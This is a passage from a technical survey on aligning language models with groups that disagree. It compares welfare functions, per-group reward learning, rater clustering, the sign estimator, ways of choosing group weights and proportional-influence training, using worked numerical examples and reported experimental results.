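Epstein and Segal also derive a welfare function from a preference for fair lotteries. They require that, when two options are equally good overall but people disagree about which is better, a 50-50 lottery between them is better than either. Together with Pareto, continuity and a symmetry condition on lotteries, this implies that welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people, one such function is the product of their expected utilities, which ranks policies the same way as equally weighted Nash welfare. With three or more people the product is no longer quadratic, so the argument supports ex ante Nash welfare only for two groups.

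Diamond's intuition and Fan and colleagues' preference for the sure outcome are compatible. Neither pure version of Nash welfare satisfies both, but an average of the two versions does. With equal weights, the direct gift scores 0, a sure (0.01, 0.01) scores 0.01, the coin toss scores 0.25 and a sure (0.49, 0.49) scores 0.49. The equal weights are arbitrary, so a developer who used such an average would have to defend one more value judgement.

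Requirements about when society decides also limit which welfare functions are available. *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) proves that a Pareto-optimal rule satisfying a linearity condition must be utilitarian. Linearity means, roughly, that each person's expected utility is the same whether society decides in advance or waits to see which situation arises. A weaker condition, concavity, requires only that nobody expects to lose from deciding in advance. Together with Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, concavity leaves only utilitarian and egalitarian rules.

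Nash welfare satisfies the other two conditions, so under it, deciding in advance must sometimes leave a group worse off than deciding prompt by prompt. Suppose that on half of all prompts two groups can divide 10 points of reward in any way, and on the other half the only good answer gives them (10, 2). Maximizing Nash welfare on each prompt gives (5, 5) and (10, 2), so the groups average 7.5 and 3.5. Maximizing the Nash welfare of the averages, which requires deciding in advance, gives group 2 nine of the 10 points on the first kind of prompt, and both groups average 5.5. Deciding in advance therefore lowers group 1's average by 2 points and raises group 2's by the same amount.

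### What training methods optimise

| Training objective | Averages over answers before applying the welfare function | Averages over prompts before applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of group rewards | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |
| Maximin or Nash welfare on group values | Yes | Yes |
| The same, restricted to deterministic policies | Nothing to average | Yes |
| Welfare function applied to each answer's rewards | No | No |

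MaxMin-RLHF belongs in the second row because it maximises the lowest expected reward, and the reward-based method of Zhong and colleagues belongs in the third. The restriction can change the result. If B were worth 0.49 to each half instead of 0.5, training a random policy on the same Nash objective would favour the coin toss between A and C. Methods that minimise worst-group loss also average over each group's prompts, but they don't fit the table because they measure how well a model predicts choices, not what people receive. Brodkey and colleagues guarantee each group's expected welfare over a lottery of responses to one prompt, so their method averages over answers but can't offset losses on one prompt with gains on another.

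For someone who uses a model every day, the average is a reasonable measure. If the model chooses between A and C independently and with equal probability each time, a user who asks 100 questions will nearly always get their preferred answer between 40 and 60 times. A user who asks once either gets their preferred answer or doesn't, and if the question is about a medical symptom or an eviction notice, later answers can't make up for a bad one. The equal chance also depends on how the developer runs the model. Many systems sample in a way that makes likely answers even more likely, and some always give the most likely answer, so if the trained model gives A a 51% probability and C 49%, those systems give everyone A.

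Ex post training is closer to what a one-time user needs, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum either. If the lowest group reward is 0 for half of a policy's answers and 10 for the other half, the policy averages 5 and scores higher than one whose lowest reward is always 4. A developer who wants a minimum for every answer has to impose it directly, for example by rejecting any response that a group's reward model scores below a set level.

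## Learning a reward for each group and the data it takes

A developer needs a reward function for every group before applying any of these welfare functions. If each comparison carries its rater's group label, the developer can fit a reward to each group's comparisons separately, or fit all the rewards together to make use of what the groups have in common. If the groups are unknown, an algorithm has to sort the raters into groups while fitting the rewards. These methods need very different amounts of data, and when there isn't enough, the smallest groups usually get the least accurate rewards.

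### Separate rewards for labelled groups

The simplest method fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each group's comparisons. Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained a single reward model on the pooled choices of raters simulated by GPT-4, who had two different sets of preferences. When the two types were equally common, the model predicted 66.8% of one type's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When one type outnumbered the other ten to one, it predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. They also prove that, for rewards that are linear in a set of features, the pooled reward stays at least a minimum distance from a group's own reward even with unlimited comparisons. That distance grows as the group's share of raters shrinks and as its choices become more distinctive.

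Fitting each group's reward separately removes this bias but leaves less data for each fit. Theoretical work usually describes a response by $d$ numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, which a pretrained language model computes just before its output layer, and assumes that group $g$'s reward is a weighted sum $\theta_g^\top\phi(x,y)$. Fitting the reward then means estimating $d$ weights. With $n$ comparisons, the typical error in predicting the reward gap between two responses like those the group's raters compared is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. A group with 1% as many comparisons as another therefore has about ten times the error.

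A maximin objective can't protect a group if the reward learned for that group is wrong. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues that trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a majority who like positive reviews and a minority who like short ones. As the minority's share of the comparisons fell from 20% to 1%, the trained model served the minority worse and fell further behind a model trained on the true rewards. The minority did nearly as well as the majority only once it supplied about 20% of the comparisons.

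### A shared representation with a head for each group

Groups that disagree may still care about the same few qualities, such as length or politeness, and differ in how much weight they give each. Zhong and colleagues build this into the model by writing

$$\theta_g = U a_g,$$

where $U$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $r$ columns that all groups share, and $a_g$ is a short list of $r$ weights belonging to group $g$, often called its head. With $d=1000$ and $r=5$, each group has 5 weights of its own instead of 1,000. The method estimates $U$ and all the heads together by maximum likelihood. Every group's comparisons help to find the shared qualities, but the groups keep separate rewards.

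Suppose there are $M$ groups with $n$ comparisons each. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every group's error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac M\delta\right)}.$$

The first term comes from learning a group's own head, and other groups' data can't reduce it. The second comes from learning the shared matrix, and all $Mn$ comparisons help reduce it. The third is there because the bound must hold for all groups at once.

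Separate fitting has $d$ in place of the bracket. Ignoring constants, the second term is smaller than $d$ only when $M$ exceeds $r^2\log d$, or about 173 groups for $r=5$ and $d=1000$. The table uses these values of $r$ and $d$, with $\delta=0.05$.

| Groups | Value of the bracket | Comparisons needed per group, relative to separate fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17,300 | 17 times as many |
| 100 | 1,760 | 1.8 times as many |
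| 173 | 1,030 | about the same |
| 1,000 | 208 | about a fifth |
| 10,000 | 54 | about a twentieth |

The threshold falls to 28 groups when $r=2$ and rises to 691 when $r=10$. A developer who divides people by gender or by a handful of countries is usually far below it, while one who treats every person as a group may be well above it.

But these are upper limits on the error, so a larger limit doesn't prove that sharing is worse. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simulation with 24 groups, 24 features and a rank of 3, for which the threshold would be about 29 groups. Joint fitting still led to better policies than separate fitting at every sample size they tried, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per group. Two pooled reward models also did worse than joint fitting, and the gap stayed large as the data grew.

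The theorem requires the groups' heads to differ enough to reveal all $r$ shared directions, which takes at least $r$ groups. It also requires many more comparisons from each group than there are features. With 1,000 features, each group would need to give well over 1,000 comparisons, but the median rater in PRISM gave 19. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a developer who treats each person as a group, although sharing would save the most data in that case.

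*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* treats each person as a group. The part of the reward model that everyone shares can be a neural network instead of a matrix, and each person has their own head of $k$ weights. One part of the error shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. The other is roughly $k$ divided by the person's own number of comparisons, so it shrinks only when that person provides more. For a new user, the method freezes the shared part and fits only that user's $k$ weights.

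This bound multiplies the personal part by about 70 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, and by about 3,000 when they lie between −2 and 2. Large reward gaps are hard to measure because raters pick the same response nearly every time, whether the gap is 3 or 4. A few dozen comparisons per person may work in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

### Testing the shared method on small minorities

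Mukherjee and colleagues combine a shared layer with maximin training, making each group's reward a weighted average of $K$ shared rewards. They state that every group's error then shrinks with the total number of comparisons, not with the group's own number. That can't be true without some minimum amount of data from each group, because nothing would determine the weights of a group that supplied no comparisons, however much data the others supplied. The bound of Zhong and colleagues is more believable on this point because it keeps a term for each group's own head.

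They also work out how many comparisons are enough for the trained policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best maximin value. This number is the larger of two quantities. The first grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as in ordinary preference training, so halving the tolerated error takes four times the data. The second is the number of comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group. It grows roughly as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures the gap between that group and the next worst-off, so halving the gap takes about sixteen times the data.

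Nearly tied groups are hard to tell apart, but the way Mukherjee and colleagues measure $\Delta$ is doubtful. They take the worst-off group to be the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning it is spread most evenly over responses. Suppose one group's rewards for two responses are 10 and 9, and another's are 0 and −5. The second group is worse off under every policy, but they would pick the first, because its ideal policy is more evenly spread. Adding a constant to a group's rewards can also change which group is worst off without changing the entropy. The result would need rewards with a common baseline, which comparisons don't provide.

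The experiments used simulated groups and small models. For the film reviews, the policy was GPT-2. The majority preferred short reviews, and the minority's reward gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both groups cared a little about correctness, but the majority cared mostly about brevity and the minority mostly about being taught through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score under maximin training with each kind of reward.

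| Minority's share of comparisons | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Trained on the true rewards | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing a layer across groups helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate rewards did better once the minority supplied 15% or more of the data. This may be because the shared layer limits the rewards each group can learn, which matters more when a group has enough data to learn its own. Separate rewards also scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% one. More data should not make a reward worse, so results probably vary considerably between training runs.

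With only two groups, the bound of Zhong and colleagues gives no reason to expect a gain from sharing. The gain more likely arose because the groups were designed to have overlapping preferences. The majority's reviews taught the model about brevity, which the minority also wanted, and in mathematics the majority's data taught it about correctness, which both groups wanted. Two groups with opposite preferences would be a harder test of sharing.

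### Clustering raters when labels are missing

If nobody has recorded which group a rater belongs to, a developer can infer it from the rater's choices. The usual tool is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the groups and fitting the rewards. The version that Chakraborty and colleagues use works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
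2. For every rater, compute how probable all of that rater's choices are under each reward model, and assign the rater to the model that makes them most probable.
3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose a rater has made three choices. The first group's reward model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.336. The second group's model gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.18. All-or-nothing assignment puts the rater in the first group and uses their three comparisons to refit only that group's model. If the groups were equally large, textbook EM would put the rater in the first group with a probability of 65% and use the comparisons to refit both models, with weights of 0.65 and 0.35. All-or-nothing assignment is simpler, but it treats a borderline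 rater as if their group were certain.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the loop on 60 raters simulated by GPT-4, half with each of two preference types, using reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. After the fourth round, the loop had put every rater in the right group. Results were similar across three pairs of preference types. They then used the learned rewards in their maximin training.

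This case was easy because the number of types was known, the types were equally common, and all the raters of a type followed the same instructions. Real raters may not fall into such clean types. EM can also settle on a poor grouping if it starts badly. In the extreme case, it starts with two identical reward models, which explain every rater equally well, so the raters' choices give it no basis for separating the models.

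The number of comparisons per rater also matters. Suppose two types of rater have opposite preferences on every question, with a reward gap of 1, so each rater gives their own type's preferred answer 73% of the time. Even a developer who knew both rewards exactly would assign about 1.5% of raters to the wrong type after seeing 19 answers from each. If the types disagreed on only 4 of the 19 questions, the error rate would be about 18%, because the other 15 answers are equally likely from either type.

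With one comparison per rater, the loop can find groups that don't exist. Suppose everyone has the same mild preference for one response and picks it 73% of the time. A two-group fit can put everyone who picked it in one group and everyone else in the other, and each reward model then fits its raters' choices perfectly. A developer would see two groups with firm, opposite preferences, although all the raters share the same mild one.

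### Hidden types that comparisons can't reveal

Adding raters doesn't always help, because different populations can produce the same data if each rater answers only one question. This happens with the two populations in the earlier example with responses A, B and C, one split into opposed halves and the other evenly spread. Asking each rater to rank all three responses distinguishes them, because nobody in the split population puts B first, while a third of the evenly spread population does.

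Two answers per rater can also be too few. For example, three prompts might each have a formal and an informal response. In one population, people's tastes on the three prompts are unrelated, and all eight combinations of preferences are equally common. Another population has four equally common types of people, one that prefers the formal response on all three prompts and three that each prefer it on a different single prompt. If each rater compares the responses to only two of the prompts, every combination of two answers is equally common in both populations. Telling the populations apart requires raters who answer all three, because one person in eight prefers all the informal responses in the first population and nobody does in the second.

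A developer who can't label raters by group may therefore gain more from asking the same raters further questions, or from asking for rankings, than from recruiting new people. Assuming that there are only two types of rater, or that rewards depend on only a few features, may also rule out all but one explanation of the data. But then the groups come partly from the assumption, and a maximin objective would protect them as if they came entirely from the raters.

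### Choosing a policy from uncertain rewards

After fitting the rewards, Zhong and colleagues use pessimism, a standard precaution in learning from a fixed set of data, instead of maximising welfare as if the rewards were correct. They put a confidence set around each group's estimated weights, score every policy with the least favourable weights in those sets, and choose the policy with the best score. Suppose response A has an estimated value of 0.8, but its true value could be as low as 0.3 because few raters have judged anything like it. Response B has an estimated value of 0.6 and could be as low as 0.5. Pessimism selects B, although A has the higher estimate.

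Pessimism can change which group a maximin objective protects. Suppose a policy is worth 0.6 to a well-studied group, give or take 0.05, and 0.7 to a little-studied group, give or take 0.3. The first group has the lower estimate, but subtracting the uncertainty gives 0.55 and 0.4, so the objective protects the second group instead. This is a sensible precaution if the group has few labels because the developer neglected it, but it also means that a group can gain priority just by being small.

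The policy's loss of welfare is at most a constant times the error bound above, multiplied by the coverage coefficient

$$C^*=\max_g\left\|\Sigma_g^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))\big]\right\|.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $\Sigma_g$ measures how much the responses in group $g$'s comparisons differed along each feature. The coefficient is large when the best policy's responses depend on features that hardly varied in some group's comparisons. If the variance along the relevant feature falls from 1 to 0.01, the coefficient rises tenfold, and the group needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Only the best policy's responses need good coverage, because pessimism lowers the estimated reward of poorly covered alternatives, but every group's comparisons must cover them well, because the formula takes the maximum over groups.

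The same bound applies to the utilitarian, Nash and maximin objectives, so in this theory choosing a fairer objective doesn't slow the rate of learning. Zhong and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee a loss much below $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$, whereas the first term of their own bound is $C^*r/\sqrt n$. If groups supply different numbers of comparisons, $n$ is the smallest of those numbers, so one group with 100 comparisons sets the guarantee for everyone, even if all the others have 100,000.

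They also guarantee that the chosen policy is nearly Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative gives one group a substantial gain without making another worse off. This bound has an extra factor of $M$, so it is ten times looser with 100 groups than with 10 if we ignore the effect of more data on the shared matrix.

These guarantees all compare the chosen policy with the best deterministic one. In the earlier case where A and C are the only responses, either would count as optimal under maximin, although choosing between them by coin toss is better. The theory also assumes that the policies can be searched. Zhong and colleagues' simulation had three prompts with nine responses each, so they could check all 729 policies. Nobody can do this for a language model, so their results are more useful for planning how many comparisons to collect than as a training method.

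### Guarantees without group rewards

Some groups have preferences that no reward can represent. Suppose a third of a group ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this group gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

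For such cases Zhong and colleagues work directly with the margins, the share of a group that prefers one response minus the share that prefers the other. They average the margins over groups, subtract an allowance for uncertainty, and look for a von Neumann winner, a lottery over responses that has at least a 50% chance of being preferred to any alternative. In the example, that lottery picks each response a third of the time. But averaging the margins is utilitarian, and it doesn't produce the group values that Nash welfare and maximin need. The method also needs comparisons from every group on the relevant pairs of responses for each prompt, so it suits a short list of fixed questions.

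The groupwise method that Brodkey and colleagues published in October 2026 also avoids estimating rewards. It needs only one comparison per user because the developer can see which groups each user belongs to and doesn't have to infer hidden types. The method keeps a separate lottery over the $m$ available responses for every named group. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of that user's groups, draws one response from the mixture and another at random from the rest, and the user picks the better one. It then shifts those groups' lotteries towards the winner and gives more influence to groups whose lotteries would have done well. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

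If a group has share $p$ of $T$ users and there are $m$ possible responses, the largest average margin by which any single fixed lottery could beat the policy within that group is proportional to $\sqrt{(m-1)/(Tp)}$, up to slowly growing terms. The method chooses one of the two responses from the current policy. If it chose both at random, $m-1$ would become $m(m-1)/2$. With 100 responses, this factor would rise from 99 to 4,950, so the same guarantee would need about 50 times as many users.

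A guarantee about popularity is weaker than one about welfare. Brodkey and colleagues assume that each user's values lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a consistency parameter $\beta$. With unlimited data, the best fixed lottery for a group is worth at most 1.08 times as much to the group as the learned policy when $\beta=1$, and at most about 2.07 times as much when $\beta=4$. If $\beta$ is unbounded, so is the ratio. The guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent because someone who always picks their favourite doesn't reveal how much they prefer it. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite and the policy is allowed to give it every time, the ratio approaches 1.

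In the coffee experiment, serving the four coffees at random produced a worst-group ratio of 1.12. That was better than two methods that learned one lottery for everybody (1.25 and 1.28) and not far from the groupwise method (1.08). In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The groupwise method reached 1.07, compared with 1.36 for the main method that ignored groups. Each test covered only one question with a few fixed answers. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data, which may have favoured groups whose tastes differ clearly.

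### Choosing whose labels to buy

Human labels are expensive, so developers often pay for real answers to only some questions and use a language model to predict what each person would choose on the rest. These predictions are better for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a welfare function to choose which answers to buy.

For each person $i$ they define a supervision utility $U_i$, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the training labels about that person. A purchased label has no error, so buying it raises $U_i$. The method then maximises a weighted welfare function from the α family over these utilities. Its parameter $\rho$ equals $1-\alpha$. At each step it buys the label with the largest estimated gain, which is roughly proportional to

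$$s\,w_i\,(U_i+0.5)^{-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the expected error that the label would remove, $w_i$ is the person's weight, and 0.5 is a constant that Ding and colleagues add. At α = 6, their main inequality-averse setting, a label for someone with a utility of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally informative one for someone with a utility of 0.9. They prove that buying labels one at a time in this way gives the highest estimated welfare for a fixed budget.

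The method has to estimate $s$ before it has the person's answer, so it compares the model that supplies the labels with several reference models. If the labelling model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers the first response and the reference models average 30%, the expected squared error is 0.57, so the label is worth buying. If the reference models also give 90%, the expected error is 0.09. But if the true chance is 10% when all the models give 90%, the real error is 0.73, and the method passes over a label it should have bought. People whose preferences every language model predicts badly are likely to be among those who most need better labels.

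Ding and colleagues tested the method by hiding the labels in existing datasets and revealing only those the method selected. Their main tests used synthetic personas, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the predicted labels. On the African personas, average supervision utility was 81.9% with no labels revealed. Revealing 20% of the labels at random raised it to 85.5%, and selecting the same share with the welfare method at α = 0 raised it to 90.4%. When they doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the personas and set α to 6, that tenth's utility rose from 90.4% to 94.4%, while the average fell by about 0.1 points.

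They then trained policies on the labels with direct preference optimization and measured how well each policy predicted the personas' choices. With 20% of the true labels collected, the method closed 75–86% of the gap between training on predicted labels alone and training on all the true ones, compared with 50–59% for the best competing method. In absolute terms, its average advantage over that method was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

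The choice of welfare function mattered even less. Across four settings on two of the persona collections, no measure of the trained policy's accuracy on familiar personas changed by more than 0.13 points, while the method gained at least 0.37 points over collecting labels at random. Finding the labels that the model would get wrong evidently mattered more than deciding whose errors counted most.

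Thirteen people also ranked some of the written responses by how well they suited a described persona. The welfare method's responses had an average rank of 2.30 out of four, against 2.75 for random buying and 2.31 for training on every true label, although training on every true label ranked first more often. There were only 128 rankings, and the raters were judging on behalf of fictional people. Supervision utility measures how accurately the data describe a person. This differs from how much that person gains from the trained model, because a developer could know a group's preferences perfectly and still train a policy that ignores them.

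## Training on a weighted sum of group rewards

Once a developer has a reward for every group, the utilitarian objective is the easiest one to train. The developer chooses weights $w_g$ that add up to 1, scores each response by

$$r_w(x,y)=\sum_g w_g\,r_g(x,y),$$

and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on that score with the usual KL penalty. A policy's expected score is then exactly the weighted sum of its group values. The only extra cost is running several reward models on each response instead of one.

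A method that takes less compute fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons but gives some groups' comparisons more weight. If $\mathcal L_g(r)$ is the average Bradley–Terry loss on group $g$'s comparisons, the developer minimises $\sum_g w_g\mathcal L_g(r)$. Ordinary pooling sets each weight to the group's share of the data. This method doesn't generally maximise the weighted sum of rewards, even with unlimited data.

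### Averaging choices and averaging rewards

Suppose group $g$ values one response $\Delta_g$ points above another. The weighted sum needs the average gap, but a reweighted reward model learns the gap $\tilde\Delta$ that reproduces the average choice probability:

$$\Delta_w=\sum_g w_g\Delta_g,\qquad \sigma(\tilde\Delta)=\sum_g w_g\,\sigma(\Delta_g).$$

*The Sign Estimator* gives an example in which 70% of users value a response 1 point above the alternative and the rest value it $M$ points below. If $M=4$, the average gap is −0.5, so a weighted sum ranks the response below the alternative. But the majority choose the response 73% of the time and the minority 2%, so it wins 51.7% of comparisons and the pooled model ranks it higher. Raising $M$ to 40 lowers the average gap to −11.3 but only reduces the share of comparisons it wins to 51.2%.

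The pooled gap in this example is only about 0.07 points, so its effect depends on the KL penalty $\beta$. If both responses are equally likely under the reference model, the trained policy gives the wrong one 51.7% of the time at $\beta=1$, about two thirds of the time at $\beta=0.1$, and nearly always at $\beta=0.01$.

Different weights can correct the error on one question, but the right weights vary by question. With $M=4$, the pooled gap equals the true average if the first type supplies 50% of the comparisons instead of 70%. If the two types' gaps are only 0.2 and −0.2, 70% is already the right share. A developer who knows enough about each type's rewards to calculate these weights could add up the rewards instead.

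Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a general version of this. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, weighting answers differently by person and question can make pooled training recover any weighted average of people's utilities. They also calculate how total welfare changes when a developer counts one rater's answer to one question slightly more. The effect is the difference between the rater's choice probability and the model's, multiplied by how much welfare depends on the model's behaviour on that question. In a model trained on pooled data, these effects average zero across the data, but some can be positive and others negative. Giving more weight to the answers with positive effects would then raise total welfare.

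### Pooling as a vote

Pooled training limits how much a person's strength of feeling can count. *The Sign Estimator* proves that, when differences in features between responses are normally distributed, the pooled model learns an average of raters' utilities weighted by the average variance of each rater's choices. This variance falls as choices become more consistent, from 0.197 for someone who picks a response 73% of the time to 0.018 for someone who picks it 98% of the time.

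Under the paper's own assumptions, the weight of a very decisive rater falls in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so weight multiplied by strength levels off at a fixed amount. Such a rater still has something like one vote, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that the fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. They assume that the model chooses between two responses with the probabilities its fitted reward implies, and that it is given the same questions in use as in training. A pooled model then gives each person the same expected welfare as a system that answers each question by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. This system is what voting theorists call random dictatorship if raters always choose the response they prefer and each supplies the same share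 of the comparisons on every question.

They measured how much welfare that rule loses on four datasets of human choices. For each person they fitted a utility function over 5 to 20 features, and they calculated welfare relative to tossing a coin between the two options. The loss in the table is the share of the best attainable average welfare that is lost under random dictatorship. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people favouring the more popular and the less popular option.

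| Choices about | Loss | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Responses from language models (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Which charity should get donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The rule lost more welfare where people were more evenly split. These results are calculated from fitted preferences, and the researchers didn't train a language model under any of the rules. Assuming simple utilities seems to have mattered little. More flexible ones predicted choices clearly better only on the kidney data, and using the simple ones lost at most 4% of welfare on any dataset. The exact weighted sum also left some of the 2,387 raters in Community Alignment worse off than a coin toss would have.

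### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* proposes a way to rank responses by average utility, the utilitarian ranking, without knowing who belongs to which group. It assumes that people's preferences are symmetric around the average, so that departures of equal size in opposite directions are equally common. If two responses have the same average utility, these departures cancel and the comparisons split evenly. If one response has a higher average utility, each person is more likely to choose it than in the even case, so it is chosen in more than half of the comparisons.

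Ordinary pooled training can still get the ranking wrong under this assumption, because it fits one reward function to the size of the majority on every pair. Suppose that half of raters give detail a weight of 2 and formality a weight of −1, and the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 for detail and 0 for formality. The second half's choices influence the pooled model more because they are less decisive, so the model learns a weight for formality that is about 0.23 times its weight for detail (if the two qualities are independent and normally distributed across pairs).

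The sign estimator replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a count of wrong predictions, so only the direction of each majority matters. With unlimited data, it recovers the average person's ranking. Minimising this count exactly is computationally hard, so the method uses a smooth approximation and sharpens it during training.

The test used 200 simulated people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 interview questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each of them was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility to each simulated person, treated the average as the true utility, and compared it with reward functions learned from sampled comparisons. The angle between the learned and true weights fell from 63° with ordinary training to 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the learned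 and true utilities disagreed about the better answer fell from 11.6% to 8.2%. Sorting raters into two clusters with the algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues use also beat ordinary training, but by less, and results got worse with three or five clusters.

An angle of 41° is still a large error. The guaranteed error also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times the data. Symmetry fails when a minority cares much more than the majority, which is when group weights matter most. In the example with 70% and 30% of users, 51.7% of comparisons favour the worse response, so the sign estimator picks it too.

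### Choosing the weights

All of this assumes the weights are already chosen. Suppose a city builds an assistant for housing questions, and its residents are 60% homeowners, 30% private renters and 10% tenants in public housing. In the same order, the groups supplied 50%, 45% and 5% of the comparisons from the city's recruited raters, and they make up 10%, 40% and 50% of the assistant's users. Three policies are available. Their values to the three groups, on a common scale, are (8, 4, 2) for J, (5, 8, 3) for K and (4, 3, 8) for L.

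| Weighting | Weights | J | K | L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the comparisons | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 5.90 | 6.25 | 3.75 | K |
| Share of the population | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 6.20 | 5.70 | 4.10 | J |
| Equal per group | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 5.00 | K |
| Inverse group size | 0.11, 0.22, 0.67 | 3.11 | 4.33 | 6.44 | L |
| Share of affected users | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 3.40 | 5.20 | 5.60 | L |

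Weighting each group by its number of comparisons gives influence to whoever the developer happened to recruit. Pooling the data does this by default, though probably nobody would defend it as a principle. Population weights count every resident equally, whether or not they use the assistant, and are the weights Harsanyi's impartial observer would choose.

Equal weights give each group the same influence regardless of its size, just as each country has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. In this example, one tenant has six times the influence of one homeowner. Equal weights make sense if each group has its own claim to be represented, as patients and nurses do in a hospital, but they are hard to defend if the groups are arbitrary categories that a developer could have split differently.

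Inverse-size weights go further and give a tenant 36 times a homeowner's influence. Choosing them assumes that small groups are owed compensation, perhaps for past neglect, which needs a separate argument because smallness alone doesn't establish it. The name can also mislead, because dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its group supplied gives every group the same total weight, which is equal weighting. The table instead applies inverse-size weights to group values, which are already averages.

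Weighting each group's reward by its number of affected users gives influence to the people who bear the consequences of the answers. This suits a public service, but the number of people who use a service depends partly on how well it works for them. If tenants stop using an assistant that serves them badly, their weight falls, and the next version serves them worse. A developer can avoid this by counting the people who need the service instead of those who currently use it.

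Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that explicit weights concentrate power in whoever sets them, and that in pooled training the choice of raters already weights the groups. They leave open who should set the weights.

### Proportional influence

Weighting each group by its share of the population doesn't guarantee it the same share of the answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response, 40% prefer another, and all preferences are equally strong. Maximising the weighted sum always selects the majority's response. Choosing each response in proportion to its support would give the minority its preferred response 40% of the time, but on average only 52% of people would get the response they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% under the weighted sum.

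Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, train towards proportional influence without group labels. They define a group as everyone who ranks the same response first. Comparisons don't reveal how large these groups are, but they do set upper limits. If only 30% of people prefer response $y_i$ to some rival, at most 30% can rank it first. The method takes the lowest such limit for each response and makes the policy proportional to it:

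$$u_i=\min_{j\ne i}P(y_i\succ y_j),\qquad \pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the first section's example with responses A, B and C, every pair splits evenly, so each limit is 1/2 and the policy gives each response a third of the time. A proportional policy would give A and C half the time each and never give B. But a population spread equally over all six rankings would produce the same comparisons, and for that population giving each response a third of the time would be exactly proportional.

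Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ responses, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share in all populations. Under their method, a group with a share $w$ of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite response above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting its preferences, so a 20% group can reach at most 60%. Under an ordinary pooled reward, misreporting can sometimes take a group's favourite from narrowly losing to being chosen with certainty.

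They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary training produced a policy that beat a random film 77.8% of the time but gave some groups nothing. The proportional policy won 59.9% of the time and gave every group at least 49% of its share. They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated raters. The proportional method beat the untrained model 61.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% for direct preference optimization. Its worst-treated group received only 9% of its share, but direct preference optimization gave its worst-treated group essentially none. The two methods were much closer on more realistic prompts, with GPT-4.1 rating the responses and sorting them into groups. For style preferences, the worst-treated group received 50% of its share under the proportional method and 38% under direct preference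 optimization, with win rates of 84.0% and 84.8%.

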